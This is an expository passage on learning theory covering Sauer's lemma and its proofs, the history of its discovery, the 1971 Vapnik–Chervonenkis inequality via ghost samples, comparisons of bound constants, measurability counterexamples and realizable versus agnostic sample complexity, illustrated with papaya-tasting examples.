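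For example, if we want to label the points 1, 2 and 4 as 1, 0 and 1, the binary digits are 0, 1, 0 and the final 1. This makes θ 5/16 of a full turn, or 112.5 degrees. Multiplying θ by the three points gives angles of 112.5, 225 and 450 degrees, whose sines are positive, negative and positive.

A single real number ω can encode any number of labels in its binary digits, and the rule recovers them one by one. If ω were stored in 32 bits, the class would have at most 2³² rules and could shatter at most 32 points. Even with infinite VC dimension, the class doesn't shatter every set. For example, no sine wave labels the points 1, 2, 3, 4 as 1, 1, 0, 1. The first two labels force the angle ω to be below 90 degrees (ignoring whole turns), and the third forces it to be at least 60. Between 60 and 90 degrees, sin(4ω) is negative, so the fourth label can't be 1.

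### Sauer's lemma

By definition, a class of VC dimension d misses at least one labelling on every set of d + 1 points. That sounds like a very mild restriction. For d = 3 it rules out one labelling in 16. Sauer's lemma shows that on larger sets the restriction becomes severe. If a class has VC dimension d, then for every n

Π(n) ≤ C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d),

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. The right-hand side counts the subsets of n points that have at most d members. Call it B(n,d). For 10 points and d = 3 it is 1 + 10 + 45 + 120 = 176, out of 1,024 labellings. Ten points contain 210 different sets of four, each of which lacks at least one of its 16 patterns, and together these gaps remove more than four fifths of the labellings.

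The usual proof removes one point and compares the number of labellings before and after. *The Combinatorial Core of Learning* illustrates this with a threshold on three ordered points, which allows the labellings 000, 100, 110 and 111. Without the last point, three distinct labellings remain, 00, 10 and 11. The first two can be extended to the third point only with a 0, while 11 can be extended with either a 0 or a 1. The number of labellings of three points is therefore the 3 labellings of two points plus the 1 that extends both ways, which gives 4.

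The general proof is by induction on n. If n = 0, there is one (empty) labelling, and B(0,d) = 1. If d = 0, the class doesn't shatter even a single point, so all rules agree everywhere, there is one labelling, and B(n,0) = 1. Otherwise:

1. Take any n points and set the last one, x, aside. Suppose that a of the labellings of the other n − 1 points extend to x in one way and b of them extend in two ways. The number of labellings of all n points is a + 2b, which is (a + b) + b.
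2. The first part, a + b, is the number of labellings that the class produces on n − 1 points. By the induction hypothesis, it is at most B(n − 1, d).
3. Now consider only the b labellings that extend both ways. Suppose they shattered some set of d points. Each labelling of that set could then be combined with either label for x, so the original class would shatter d + 1 points, which it can't. These b labellings therefore have VC dimension at most d − 1, and by the induction hypothesis b is at most B(n − 1, d − 1).
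4. Pascal's rule states that C(n − 1, i) + C(n − 1, i − 1) = C(n,i). Adding it up over i gives B(n − 1, d) + B(n − 1, d − 1) = B(n,d), which completes the proof.

Blum and Sharma (2025), in *Machine Learning for Algorithm Design*, make the same argument with rules instead of labellings. They keep one representative rule for each labelling of the n − 1 points and show that the leftover rules, or "twins", have a smaller VC dimension.

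### A stronger statement

Sauer's lemma also follows from a neater fact, which Sutherland credits to Pajor: any family of labellings shatters at least as many sets as it has members. Karlin's example is the family 011, 110, 101, 100 and 111 on three points. It has five members, and it shatters five sets: the empty set, each of the three single points, and the pair made up of the second and third points. (Every non-empty family shatters the empty set, which has only one labelling.)

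The proof is again by induction, this time on the size of the family. A family with one member shatters the empty set. In a larger family, pick a point x on which some members disagree, and split the family into those that label x with 0 and those that label it with 1. By the induction hypothesis, each half shatters at least as many sets as it has members. None of these sets contains x, because all members of a half give x the same label. If only one half shatters a set T, the whole family also shatters T. If both halves shatter T, the whole family shatters both T and T with x added. So the number of sets the whole family shatters is at least the sum of the numbers for the two halves, and therefore at least the number of members in the family.

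By Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension d has at most B(n,d) labellings of n points, where B(n,d) is the number of subsets of those points of size at most d. This holds because the class shatters no subset of more than d points, and a class never has more labellings of the points than subsets it shatters.

Another proof makes it easier to see where the number B(n,d) comes from. Alon and Frankl found it independently, and Füredi and Pach (1992), in *Traces of Finite Sets*, present it as slightly longer than the usual proof but more revealing. The procedure takes one point at a time and changes each labelling's 1 at that point to 0, unless the changed labelling was already in the family. It continues through the points until nothing changes. No two labellings merge, so the size of the family stays the same, and Füredi and Pach show that the number of patterns on any subset of the points never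 goes up. In the final family, changing any 1 to a 0 always gives another member. If a labelling has 1s exactly on a set E, the family therefore contains every labelling made by switching some of those 1s off, which means that it shatters E. Since the number of patterns on E never went up, the original family shatters E too, so E has at most d points, and there are only B(n,d) such sets. Starting from the thresholds 000, 100, 110 and 111, the procedure ends with 000, 100, 010 and 001, which are all the labellings with at most one 1.

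### The form that people use

The sum B(n,d) is awkward to put into other formulas. For n ≥ d ≥ 1 it is at most (en/d)ᵈ, where e is about 2.718. The derivation takes four steps:

1. Multiply each term C(n,i) by (n/d)^(d−i). Since i ≤ d ≤ n, this factor is at least 1, so the sum doesn't get smaller.
2. Add the terms for i = d + 1 up to n. They are all positive.
3. Take the factor (n/d)ᵈ out of the sum. What remains is the sum of C(n,i)(d/n)ⁱ for i from 0 to n, which is (1 + d/n)ⁿ by the binomial theorem.
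4. Since 1 + x ≤ eˣ, this is at most eᵈ. The product is (n/d)ᵈeᵈ = (en/d)ᵈ.

For n = 100 and d = 3, the sum is 166,751 and the simpler form gives about 744,000. The simpler form is about 4.5 times larger, but the union bound depends on the logarithm of the class size, which rises only from 12.0 to 13.5. The simpler form is looser when n is close to d. It exceeds the trivial limit 2ⁿ until n is a little over three times d, whereas the sum drops below 2ⁿ as soon as n = d + 1.

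### Four points and a line

The bound in Sauer's lemma is not always exact. Lines in the plane have VC dimension d = 3, so the lemma allows up to 1 + 4 + 6 + 4 = 15 labellings of four points, but the true maximum is 14.

Lines can produce at most 14 of the 16 labellings of four points. They can't produce all 16, because lines don't shatter four points. They can't produce exactly 15 either, because their labellings come in pairs. If a line produces some labelling, we can shift it slightly so that no point lies exactly on it, then swap "tasty" and "not tasty" to get the opposite labelling. Four points at the corners of a square reach 14. Lines can accept none or all of them (2 labellings), any single corner (4), all but one corner (4), or two neighbouring corners (4). The two labellings they can't produce are those that accept one diagonal pair of corners and reject the other.

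The discrepancy grows with the number of points. Lines can label n points in n² − n + 2 ways if no three of the points lie on one line. This count grows like n², while the lemma's limit grows like n³/6. Thomas Cover counted the labellings by linear rules in his 1964 thesis, and Bottou notes in *On the Vapnik-Chevonenkis-Sauer lemma* that this earlier count is tighter than the general lemma.

| Rules | d | Most labellings of 4 points | Of 10 points | Of 100 points | Sauer's limit for 100 points |
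|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rays | 1 | 5 | 11 | 101 | 101 |
| Intervals | 2 | 11 | 56 | 5,051 | 5,051 |
| Lines in the plane | 3 | 14 | 92 | 9,902 | 166,751 |
| Convex polygons | infinite | 16 | 1,024 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | none |

For rays and intervals, the bound in Sauer's lemma equals the number of labellings for every n. The same is true for the class of all rules that accept at most d inputs, which produces all the labellings with at most d 1s and no others. Any general improvement on the bound must therefore use some property of the class besides its VC dimension, such as the pairing of labellings for lines. Füredi and Pach note that many different families reach the bound, and Bollobás and Radcliffe (1995), in *Defect Sauer results*, give a criterion for recognising them.

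One of the exact cases is the old geometry problem of how many regions n lines can cut the plane into. Lecture notes from UC Irvine solve it with Sauer's lemma. They describe each region by a string of n bits that records which side of each line it lies on. If these strings shattered three of the lines, those three would cut the plane into eight regions, but three lines make at most seven. So the strings have VC dimension at most 2, and by Sauer's lemma there are at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 regions. Lines in general position reach this number. In 1971, Vapnik and Chervonenkis had worked in the opposite direction, counting regions to find the growth function of half-spaces that don't contain the origin, then using the recurrence for regions in the induction for the general lemma.

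### Who proved it first

The lemma is called the Sauer, Sauer–Shelah, Sauer–Shelah–Perles or Vapnik–Chervonenkis lemma. Its discoverers worked in three fields and mostly didn't know of each other.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis announced it as a theorem, without proof, in their short 1968 note. Richard Dudley, an American probabilist, reviewed the note favourably for *Mathematical Reviews*, and Vapnik later told Bottou that this review helped them get permission to publish the full paper. The journal received that paper, which included the proof, in May 1969 and published it in 1971.

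Norbert Sauer's paper appeared in July 1972. The only motive he states is that Paul Erdős had passed the question on to him in Nice. This is odd, because the journal received the manuscript in February 1970, before the mathematical congress in Nice that September. In *About the origins of the VC lemma*, Bottou (2011) reports that he asked Sauer, who remembered Erdős bringing up the question on a visit to Calgary and said he had found a proof within a few weeks. Bottou thinks it likely that the 1968 note and Dudley's review had put the question into circulation, which is plausible but has not been shown.

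Saharon Shelah's contribution was the hardest to track down. He states the exact bound in one sentence at the end of the first section of *A Combinatorial Problem; Stability and Order for Models and Theories* (1972), where he turns briefly to finite sets. He credits the result to himself and Micha Perles and adds that Sauer proved it later and independently, but he gives no proof. The paper is about infinite sets and mathematical logic, and several people who looked for the lemma in it didn't find it. Michael Steele, who coined the term "shattered", wrote that he couldn't see his way to it "through the thicket of mathematical logic". Sauer had heard a story that Shelah once asked Perles to prove such a lemma, that Perles did, and that both then forgot about it and Shelah asked him again.

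The logician Shelah defined a property of formal theories called the independence property. Michael Laskowski later noticed that a complete first-order theory lacks this property exactly when every family of sets defined by one of its formulas has finite VC dimension. *Vapnik-Chervonenkis Density in some Theories without the Independence Property, I* (2011) recounts that logic thus provided ready-made examples of families with finite VC dimension, and that Karpinski and Macintyre used the connection to bound VC dimensions with neural networks in mind.

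Dudley told Bottou that Vapnik and Chervonenkis's 1971 lemma is slightly weaker than Sauer's, and their paper shows that he was right. Instead of the VC dimension d, they use the smallest number of points that the class doesn't shatter, which is d + 1. Their sum of binomial coefficients therefore runs up to d + 1 instead of stopping at d, and the resulting polynomial has degree d + 1. For d = 3 and 100 points, their bound is about 4.1 million, while Sauer's is 166,751. For rays, they work out the exact value n + 1, but their general theorem gives only n² + 1.

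The weakness comes from the base case of their induction. A class that doesn't shatter even one point has exactly one labelling, but their base case uses only the fact that it has fewer than n + 1. Their inductive step is the same as in the proof above, with labellings that extend in one way or two, and the initial slack remains in the final bound.

Bottou's comparison describes h as the VC dimension but gives Sauer's sum as running up to h − 1. For rays, with h = 1, that would allow only one labelling for any number of points. The comparison is right if h means d + 1. The difference hardly matters in learning theory, since it only replaces d by d + 1 in the final bounds. Vapnik and Chervonenkis had the exact version in their 1974 book.

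*Sauer-Shelah Lemma* (Keskin, 2025) gives a machine-checked proof of both the standard and the stronger form of the lemma in the proof assistant Isabelle, and *Formal Learning Theory Kernel* includes a version in Lean.

### Exponential or polynomial, and nothing between

No class has a growth function that grows faster than every polynomial but more slowly than 2ⁿ, as 2 to the power √n does. Schapire and Feng (2008) state in *Theoretical Machine Learning* that either the VC dimension is infinite and Π(n) = 2ⁿ for every n, or it is some finite d and Π(n) grows no faster than a constant times nᵈ. A class is in the second case if Π(n) falls short of 2ⁿ for even one value of n, even by one labelling.

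This matters because the sample size for a finite class depends on ln M, which must be small compared with n. For a class with infinite VC dimension, ln Π(n)/n is always ln 2, or about 0.69, whatever the sample size. For a class with VC dimension 3, the ratio is at most 0.12 with 100 examples and 0.0026 with 10,000.

However, the change from exponential to polynomial growth may not happen until n is large. A class with d = 1,000,000 can produce every labelling of some set of a million points. At n = 2d + 1, the lemma's upper bound is still exactly half of all possible labellings. The polynomial bound is useful only when n is many times larger than d.

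A prediction game from *The Combinatorial Core of Learning* uses the count to limit mistakes without any probability. Suppose a taster knows the colour and softness of 738 papayas in advance and has to guess whether each is tasty, learning the answer after every guess. Suppose some rectangle labels all 738 correctly. The taster lists every labelling of these papayas that a rectangle can produce, at most Π(738) in total. For each papaya, the taster guesses what the majority of the remaining labellings predict, then crosses off those that were wrong. Each mistake removes at least half of the list, and the true labelling stays on it, so the taster makes at most log₂ Π(738) mistakes. With d = 4, Sauer's lemma limits the list to about 12.3 billion labellings, which means at most 33 mistakes. If every labelling were possible, the same argument would only limit the mistakes to 738, one for each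 papaya.

For random samples, we can't yet replace M with Π(n) in the union bound. The union bound requires a list of rules fixed before the data are seen, whereas the list of labellings depends on which papayas are sampled. Two rules that agree on the whole sample can also have very different true errors, so a bound on true error can't count them as one. Vapnik and Chervonenkis solved both problems by comparing the sample with a second, imaginary one.

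## How do the two results combine into one bound?

Replacing M with Π(n) in the bound for a finite class does not give a valid bound. It would imply that the probability of some rule having a gap above ε is at most 2Π(n) exp(−2nε²), a false formula that Iosevich, Vagharshakyan and Wyman (2026) give as the classical theorem in *A Refinement of Vapnik–Chervonenkis' Theorem*. Suppose every papaya is tasty, colour and softness vary continuously, and the class contains all rules that answer "tasty" on at most ten inputs. These rules can label ten papayas in all 1,024 ways, so for n = 10 and ε = 0.9 the formula gives 2,048 · exp(−16.2), or about 0.0002. The true probability is 1, because whatever ten papayas the learner draws, the class contains the rule that accepts only those ten, which has an empirical error of 0 and a true error of 1.

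Their proof picks one representative rule for each labelling and applies the union bound to these representatives. But the representatives depend on the sample, and rules with the same labelling can have very different true errors.

A correct proof needs a list of labellings fixed before the random part of the experiment begins, and a version of the gap that depends only on those labellings. Vapnik and Chervonenkis got both from a ghost sample, a second set of n independent examples from D. It appears only in the proof, so nobody has to collect it. We write L̂′(h) for the fraction of ghost examples that h mislabels.

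### Replacing the true error

The first step, called symmetrisation, replaces the true error by the error on the ghost sample. If n ≥ 2/ε², then

P( some rule has |L(h) − L̂(h)| > ε ) ≤ 2 P( some rule has |L̂′(h) − L̂(h)| ≥ ε/2 ).

The proof draws the real sample first and the ghost sample afterwards:

1. Suppose the real sample is bad, meaning that at least one rule has a gap above ε. Pick one such rule and call it g. The choice of g depends on the real sample only.
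2. The ghost sample is independent of the real one, so from its point of view g is a rule fixed in advance. L̂′(g) therefore has expectation L(g), and its variance is at most 1/(4n).
3. By Chebyshev's inequality, L̂′(g) misses L(g) by more than ε/2 with probability at most (1/(4n)) / (ε/2)² = 1/(nε²). This is at most 1/2, because n ≥ 2/ε².
4. With probability at least 1/2, then, L̂′(g) is within ε/2 of L(g). Since L̂(g) is more than ε away from L(g), the two empirical errors differ by at least ε/2.

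So whenever the real sample is bad, the ghost sample has at least an even chance of showing it. The rule that memorises its sample is easy to detect this way, because it makes no mistakes on the real papayas but gets about half of the ghost papayas wrong.

Step 2 of the proof accounts for selection. It defines g as the worst rule in the class for the real sample, so g depends on that sample, and then tests g on fresh data, as a careful analyst would with a held-out test set.

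### Swapping papayas between the samples

The true error no longer appears, and the event depends only on the 2n examples in the two samples. These are all independent draws from D, so we can generate the samples in a different order without changing any probability. We first draw all 2n examples and arrange them in n pairs. We then toss a fair coin for each pair to decide which member goes into the real sample and which into the ghost sample.

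After the first stage, the 2n examples and their correct labels are fixed, so a rule's labelling of the 2n inputs determines which of them it gets wrong. Kandasamy, Kiefel and Salzer (2023), in *PAC bound in a finite VC class, Proof of Sauer's lemma*, point out that this correspondence is one-to-one, so there are exactly as many patterns of mistakes as labellings. The class can therefore produce at most Π(2n) patterns, and these patterns are all fixed before the first coin toss. Rules with the same pattern have the same L̂ and L̂′ however the coins fall, so one representative per pattern is enough.

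Take one pattern. The difference L̂′ − L̂ is an average of n terms, one for each pair. If the rule gets both members of a pair right or both wrong, the term is 0. If it gets only one of them wrong, the term is +1 or −1 with equal probability, depending on the coin. The terms are independent, have expectation zero and lie between −1 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality requires values between 0 and 1, so halve each term and add 1/2. A deviation of t in the original average is then a deviation of t/2 in the new one, and

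P( |L̂′ − L̂| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 exp(−2n(t/2)²) = 2 exp(−nt²/2).

With t = ε/2, this bound is 2 exp(−nε²/8). To see why the probability is small, suppose a rule makes six mistakes across ten pairs, each in a different pair. The rule has no errors on the real sample only if all six coin flips put the mistake in the ghost sample, which has probability 1/64.

The union bound over at most Π(2n) patterns gives a bound of 2Π(2n) exp(−nε²/8). This holds for every set of 2n examples, so it also holds for a random one. Symmetrisation then doubles the bound to 4Π(2n) exp(−nε²/8).

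The version with coins is from Bousquet, Boucheron and Lugosi, in *Statistical Learning Theory*. Vapnik and Chervonenkis instead shuffled all 2n examples and had to bound the chance that a random half contains too many of the mistakes. They omitted that calculation, calling it "simple but long". Seldin replaces it with Hoeffding's inequality for sampling without replacement. If the error rates on the two halves differ by ε/2, each is ε/4 away from the average over all 2n examples, so the exponent is 2n(ε/4)², which is again nε²/8.

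### The inequality of 1971

The result is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis inequality:

P( some rule in the class has a gap above ε ) ≤ 4Π(2n) exp(−nε²/8).

Vapnik and Chervonenkis state it for n ≥ 2/ε². For smaller n it is also true, but trivially, because the right-hand side is then more than 3. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives the equivalent bound on the gap. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the class satisfies

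|L(h) − L̂(h)| ≤ √( 8(ln Π(2n) + ln(4/δ)) / n ).

Sauer's lemma comes in only at this point. If the class has VC dimension d ≥ 1 and 2n ≥ d, then Π(2n) ≤ (2en/d)ᵈ, and the bound becomes

|L(h) − L̂(h)| ≤ √( 8(d ln(2en/d) + ln(4/δ)) / n ).

The bound does not depend on the distribution D. For any finite d, the logarithm grows much more slowly than n, so the bound tends to zero, roughly like √(d ln n / n). This proves that every class of finite VC dimension has the uniform convergence property. If d is infinite, ln Π(2n) equals 2n·ln 2, so the n cancels and the bound never falls below 3.3, which is useless because the gap can't exceed 1.

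Vapnik and Chervonenkis also showed that if d is finite and a learner keeps adding examples to the same sample, the largest gap in the class tends to zero with probability 1. This follows from a standard lemma of probability theory, because the failure probabilities have a finite sum over all n large enough for the inequality to apply.

### 128,000 papayas

Suppose a straight line separates tasty from other papayas in the plane of colour and softness, and the learner wants ε = δ = 0.05. With these values ε²/8 is 1/3,200, so the inequality requires

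n ≥ 3,200 · (ln 80 + ln Π(2n)).

The unknown n appears on both sides, so we guess a value, compute the right-hand side, use the result as the next guess, and repeat until the value settles, which takes a few rounds. For lines, d = 3, and the sum of binomial coefficients in Sauer's lemma gives about 127,800 examples. The simpler form (2en/d)ᵈ gives about 133,000, and the exact growth function of lines, (2n)² − 2n + 2 for 2n points, gives about 91,600.

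For one line fixed in advance, 738 examples were enough. The guarantee for all lines is weak even with larger samples. It allows the training error and the true error to differ by up to 45 percentage points with 1,000 examples, 16 with 10,000 and 5.6 with 100,000.

Only part of the increase from 738 comes from having many lines to choose from. If we set Π(2n) to 1, as for a class with a single rule, the formula still requires about 14,000 examples, 19 times as many as Hoeffding's inequality does. Nearly all of this loss is in the exponent, which is nε²/8 instead of 2nε² and so 16 times smaller:

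- Symmetrisation accounts for a factor of 4. It allows the ghost error to miss the true error by ε/2, which leaves only ε/2 for the difference between the samples, and the exponent depends on the square.
- The comparison of two samples accounts for the other factor of 4. Each term in the average ranges over an interval of length 2 instead of 1.

The number 4 in front of Π(2n) matters much less because it enters through its logarithm. One factor of 2 covers gaps in both directions and the other comes from symmetrisation. Each adds roughly 2,200 examples. The symmetrisation factor is almost entirely unnecessary at n = 127,800, since by step 3 the ghost sample fails to reveal a bad rule with probability at most 1/(nε²), which is 0.3%. Counting labellings of 2n points instead of n adds about 7,000 more examples.

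### Cheaper ghosts

The halving of ε is avoidable. *A uniform relative deviation inequality for VC-subgraph classes* (2026) avoids it in a related problem, where the gap is measured relative to the size of the error, by using Jensen's inequality. This inequality says that a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function. The same idea works for the ordinary gap, because the true error L(h) is the average of L̂′(h) over all possible ghost samples and exponentials are convex. So for any λ > 0, the expectation of exp(λ · the largest L − L̂) is at most the expectation of exp(λ · the largest L̂′ − L̂). Swapping pairs and adding up the patterns bounds the second expectation by Π(2n) exp(λ²/(2n)). Markov's inequality with λ = nε then bounds the probability of a gap of at least ε by Π(2n) exp(−nε²/2) for one direction, and by twice that for both. This reduces the sample size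 needed for lines from 127,800 to about 27,700.

Devroye (1982), in *Bounds for the uniform deviation of empirical measures*, recovered Hoeffding's full exponent, 2nε², with Π(n²) in place of Π(2n). The proof uses a much larger ghost sample, so that there are n² examples altogether. The error on the ghost sample is then so close to the true error that hardly any of ε has to be set aside for the difference. Because the ghost sample is imaginary, its size matters only through ln Π, which for lines only doubles, from about 3 ln n to about 6 ln n, while the exponent becomes 16 times larger.

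Other versions are weaker than the original. Lecture notes from Ohio State University give 8Π(n) exp(−nε²/32) and date it to 1971. Π(n) is correct here because, after the coin tosses, the proof splits L̂′ − L̂ into two parts, one for each sample, and each part involves labellings of only n points. If the difference is at least ε/2, one of the parts must be at least ε/4. This second halving of the threshold reduces the exponent by another factor of four.

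The table shows how many examples each bound requires for lines in the plane with ε = δ = 0.05.

| Bound on the failure probability | With Sauer's lemma | With the exact growth function |
|---|---|---|
| 8Π(n) exp(−nε²/32) | 550,000 | 395,000 |
| 4Π(2n) exp(−nε²/8), from 1971 | 127,800 | 91,600 |
| 2Π(2n) exp(−nε²/2), with Jensen's inequality | 27,700 | 19,900 |
| 4 exp(4ε + 4ε²) Π(n²) exp(−2nε²), Devroye | 11,800 | 8,100 |
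| 2 exp(−2nε²), one fixed line | 738 | 738 |

The constant in Devroye's bound comes from *Distribution-Dependent Vapnik-Chervonenkis Bounds* (Vayatis and Azencott, 1999), which compares eight such bounds with exponents from nε²/32 to 2nε². All the bounds in the table except the last are true statements about the same event, yet the largest sample size is nearly fifty times the smallest. A number quoted as "the VC bound" for a class may therefore depend more on the version of the proof than on the class. A finer way of counting, called chaining, removes the factor ln n.

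### When the distribution is known

The growth function is a maximum over all sets of points, but once the 2n examples are fixed, the union bound only requires N, the number of labellings that the class can produce on those examples. Bousquet and colleagues keep N in the proof and average over the draw of the examples, which replaces Π(2n) with the expectation of N. The logarithm of that expectation is the annealed VC entropy. The resulting bound is never worse than the one with the growth function and is better for many distributions, but a learner who doesn't know D can't calculate it.

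Vapnik and Chervonenkis used a similar quantity to determine exactly when uniform convergence holds for a given distribution. Let the VC entropy H(n) be the expectation of log₂ N for n random examples. They proved that the largest gap in the class tends to zero in probability if and only if H(n)/n tends to zero.

The ratio H(n)/n always converges to a limit c. A labelling of n + m points consists of a labelling of the first n and a labelling of the other m, so H(n + m) is at most H(n) + H(m), which guarantees convergence. The limit lies between 0 and 1, and we can think of it as the number of bits of freedom that the class retains for each additional example. Vapnik and Chervonenkis also show that (log₂ N)/n is close to c on nearly every large sample.

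Suppose c = 0. For large n, almost every draw of 2n examples then has at most 2 to the power nε²/8 labellings. The union bound over these gives at most

2 · 2^(nε²/8) · exp(−nε²/8) = 2 · (2/e)^(nε²/8),

which tends to zero because 2 is less than e.

Now suppose c > 0. Vapnik and Chervonenkis use the contrapositive of their version of Sauer's lemma. A class that shatters only a tiny fraction of a sample can't have exponentially many labellings of it at the rate c, so on most samples the class shatters at least some fixed fraction of the points. For c = 1/2, that fraction is about 11%. In a double sample, some rule therefore accepts exactly the shattered points that fell into the real sample and rejects those that fell into the ghost sample. The two samples give very different frequencies for this rule, so at least one frequency must be far from the rule's true probability. Uniform convergence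 therefore fails, and for some ε > 0, the probability that some rule has a gap above ε tends to 1.

Uniform convergence can therefore hold for a class of infinite VC dimension under some distributions. One example is the class of all rules that answer "tasty" on only finitely many inputs. If colour and softness vary continuously, n papayas are all different, so the class can label them in 2ⁿ ways and c = 1. But if the island's shops sell only 100 distinguishable kinds of papaya, the number of labellings never exceeds 2¹⁰⁰, however many papayas the learner tastes. H(n)/n is then at most 100/n, so c = 0 and uniform convergence holds. The class is the same in both cases, and a learner who knows nothing about D can't rule out the first. If the VC dimension d is finite, c is 0 for every distribution, because H(n) is at most d log₂(en/d) once n ≥ d.

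### Events that have no probability

Every step of the proof involves the probability that *some* rule in the class has a large gap. If the class is uncountable, this event is a union of uncountably many events, one for each rule, and the axioms of probability only guarantee that countable unions have a probability. Vapnik and Chervonenkis therefore assume that the largest gap is measurable, meaning that such probabilities exist. Ben-David (2015), in *Notes on Classes with Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension 1*, remarks that the later literature often doesn't mention this assumption.

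The theorem is false without it, even for a class with d = 1 in which every single rule is well behaved. Campos, Fernandes and Rodrigues (2026), in *A Borel Concept Class of VC Dimension One*, construct an example on the numbers between 0 and 1:

1. They build a chain of sets, each containing all the earlier ones, and a distribution under which every set in the chain has probability zero. The chain is so long that its union, Y, is not negligible. Every event that contains Y has probability 1.
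2. The class contains the rules that accept exactly one set in the chain, together with the rules "accept nothing" and "accept everything". All the accepted sets are nested. For any two points, the class therefore can't both accept the first alone and accept the second alone, so d = 1.
3. The learner looks at the sample points labelled 1. If there are none, it accepts nothing. If they all lie in Y, it chooses the first set in the chain that contains them all. Otherwise it accepts everything. The chosen rule always fits the sample perfectly.
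4. Let the correct answer be "accept everything". If all n sample points lie in Y, the learner picks a set of probability zero. Its empirical error is 0 and its true error is 1.

No event of probability less than 1 covers all the samples on which this happens. This is true for every n, so more data doesn't help. The example shows that ERM can fail on a class with d = 1, although some other learner might succeed on it. Earlier examples of this kind, going back to Durst and Dudley in 1980, relied on additional axioms of set theory, but this one uses only the standard axioms.

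Ben-David's example shows more simply where the proof breaks, but it requires the continuum hypothesis, which states that no set is larger than the whole numbers but smaller than the real numbers. Under that hypothesis, we can order the numbers between 0 and 1 so that each has only countably many predecessors. Each classifier in his class accepts either everything or all the predecessors of some number. Take one real example x and one ghost example y, drawn uniformly from the interval. The bad event in the proof is that x comes before y in this order. For any fixed y, only countably many x come before it, so the event has probability 0. For any fixed x, all but countably many y come after it, so the event has probability 1. Averaging over y therefore gives 0, averaging over x gives 1, and the swapping argument would give 1/2. The event has no probability, so the union bound cannot be applied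 to it.

Such classes rarely arise unless someone constructs them deliberately. Pestov (2011), in *PAC learnability versus VC dimension*, notes that the theorem holds for every countable class and for every universally separable one. In a universally separable class, countably many of the rules can approximate all the others at every input. Lines in the plane qualify, because lines with rational coefficients can approximate any line in this way.

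*Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning* (Gupta, 2026) covers a wider range of classes in the realizable setting, where some rule in the class has zero true error. It requires only that an ordinary measurable formula compute each rule's answer from the input and a list of real parameters. The condition "these parameters produce a large difference between these two samples" then defines a well-behaved set. The set of sample pairs for which some parameters produce such a difference can be more complicated, but it always has a probability. Gupta checked the main results in the proof assistant Lean. A computer that stores each parameter in a fixed number of bits can represent only finitely many rules with a given number of parameters, so all these probabilities exist for the classes that programs search in practice.

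## How many examples are enough, and how many are necessary?

Repeated guessing gave 127,800 examples for lines in the plane, but we would have to start again for every new choice of d, ε and δ. A general formula needs n alone on one side. With Sauer's lemma in its simpler form, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis inequality requires

n ≥ (8/ε²) · (d ln(2en/d) + ln(4/δ)),

and the n inside the logarithm is in the way.

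### Taking n out of the logarithm

Since ln x ≤ x − 1 for every positive x, setting x = an gives ln n ≤ an − 1 + ln(1/a) for any a > 0. This bounds the logarithm by a straight line whose slope a we can choose.

1. Take a = ε²/(16d). The only term on the right that contains n is (8d/ε²) ln n, and it is now at most n/2 + (8d/ε²)(ln(16d/ε²) − 1).
2. Subtract n/2 from both sides and multiply by 2.
3. The leftover d ln(2e/d) equals d(1 + ln 2 − ln d). Its 1 and its ln d cancel against those from step 1.

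So it is enough to have

n ≥ (16/ε²) · (d ln(32/ε²) + ln(4/δ)).

This number of examples is of order (d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε². For lines with ε = δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 210,000 examples, while finding n by trial and error with the same form of Sauer's lemma gives 133,000. The difference comes from step 1, which gives up half of n to remove the logarithm. Giving up only a tenth of n, with a = ε²/(80d), reduces the formula's result to 133,600.

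The sample complexity of a learning problem is the number of examples needed to guarantee accuracy ε with probability at least 1 − δ for any distribution. The formula applies in the agnostic setting, where no rule in the class need be perfect. ERM's true error can exceed the best rule's by up to twice the largest gap between training and true error, so guaranteeing a line whose error is within 5 percentage points of the best line's requires gaps of at most 2.5 points. Reducing the allowed gap from 5 points to 2.5 raises the requirement from 127,800 examples to about 569,000, using the exact sum in Sauer's lemma.

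### When some rule is perfect

In the realizable setting, ERM always finds a rule with no training errors, and far fewer examples are enough.

Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1989), in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, start with a case that needs no growth function. Suppose the tasty papayas are exactly those inside some upright rectangle, and the learner draws the smallest rectangle around the tasty papayas in the sample. This rectangle lies inside the true one, so the learner's only mistakes are tasty papayas in the margin between the two. Along each side of the true rectangle, the proof marks off the narrowest strip that has probability at least ε/4. (If the whole rectangle has probability below ε, the error is also below ε.) Once the sample contains a papaya from each of the four strips, the margin lies within the strips and the error is at most ε. The sample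 misses a given strip with probability at most (1 − ε/4)ⁿ, so it misses at least one with probability at most 4 exp(−nε/4). For ε = δ = 0.05, 351 examples are enough.

In the realisable setting, the sample size grows like 1/ε because one mistake is enough to rule out a rule, and a rule with true error ε makes its first mistake after 1/ε examples on average. In the agnostic setting, the learner may have to tell a rule with a true error of 30% from one with 35%. Both make many mistakes, so the learner has to compare how many each makes. If their true errors differ by ε, their mistake counts over n examples differ by nε on average. Each count fluctuates by about √n, so the difference exceeds the fluctuations only once n is of order 1/ε².

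For a general class, Blumer and colleagues adapt the ghost sample argument. They bound the probability that some rule has no errors on the real sample but a true error above ε:

1. Suppose such a rule exists, and pick one, g, by looking only at the real sample. On the ghost sample, the expected number of g's mistakes is more than nε. If n ≥ 2/ε, it makes at least nε/2 mistakes there with probability greater than 1/2. (For n ≥ 8/ε this follows from Chebyshev's inequality, and smaller n require a check of cases.)
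2. So the probability we want is at most twice the probability that some rule makes no mistakes on the real sample and at least nε/2 on the ghost sample.
3. Fix the 2n examples, arrange them in pairs, and toss a coin for each pair as before. Take a pattern with k ≥ nε/2 mistakes. All k must land in the ghost sample. If two of them share a pair this is impossible, and otherwise it has probability 2⁻ᵏ, which is at most 2^(−nε/2).
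4. There are at most Π(2n) patterns, so the union bound and the factor of 2 from step 2 give

P( some rule has L̂(h) = 0 and L(h) > ε ) ≤ 2Π(2n) · 2^(−nε/2).

(Blumer and colleagues shuffle all 2n examples instead of swapping pairs, with the same result.) The proof doesn't use Hoeffding's inequality, because it only has to bound the chance that all the mistakes fall in one sample.

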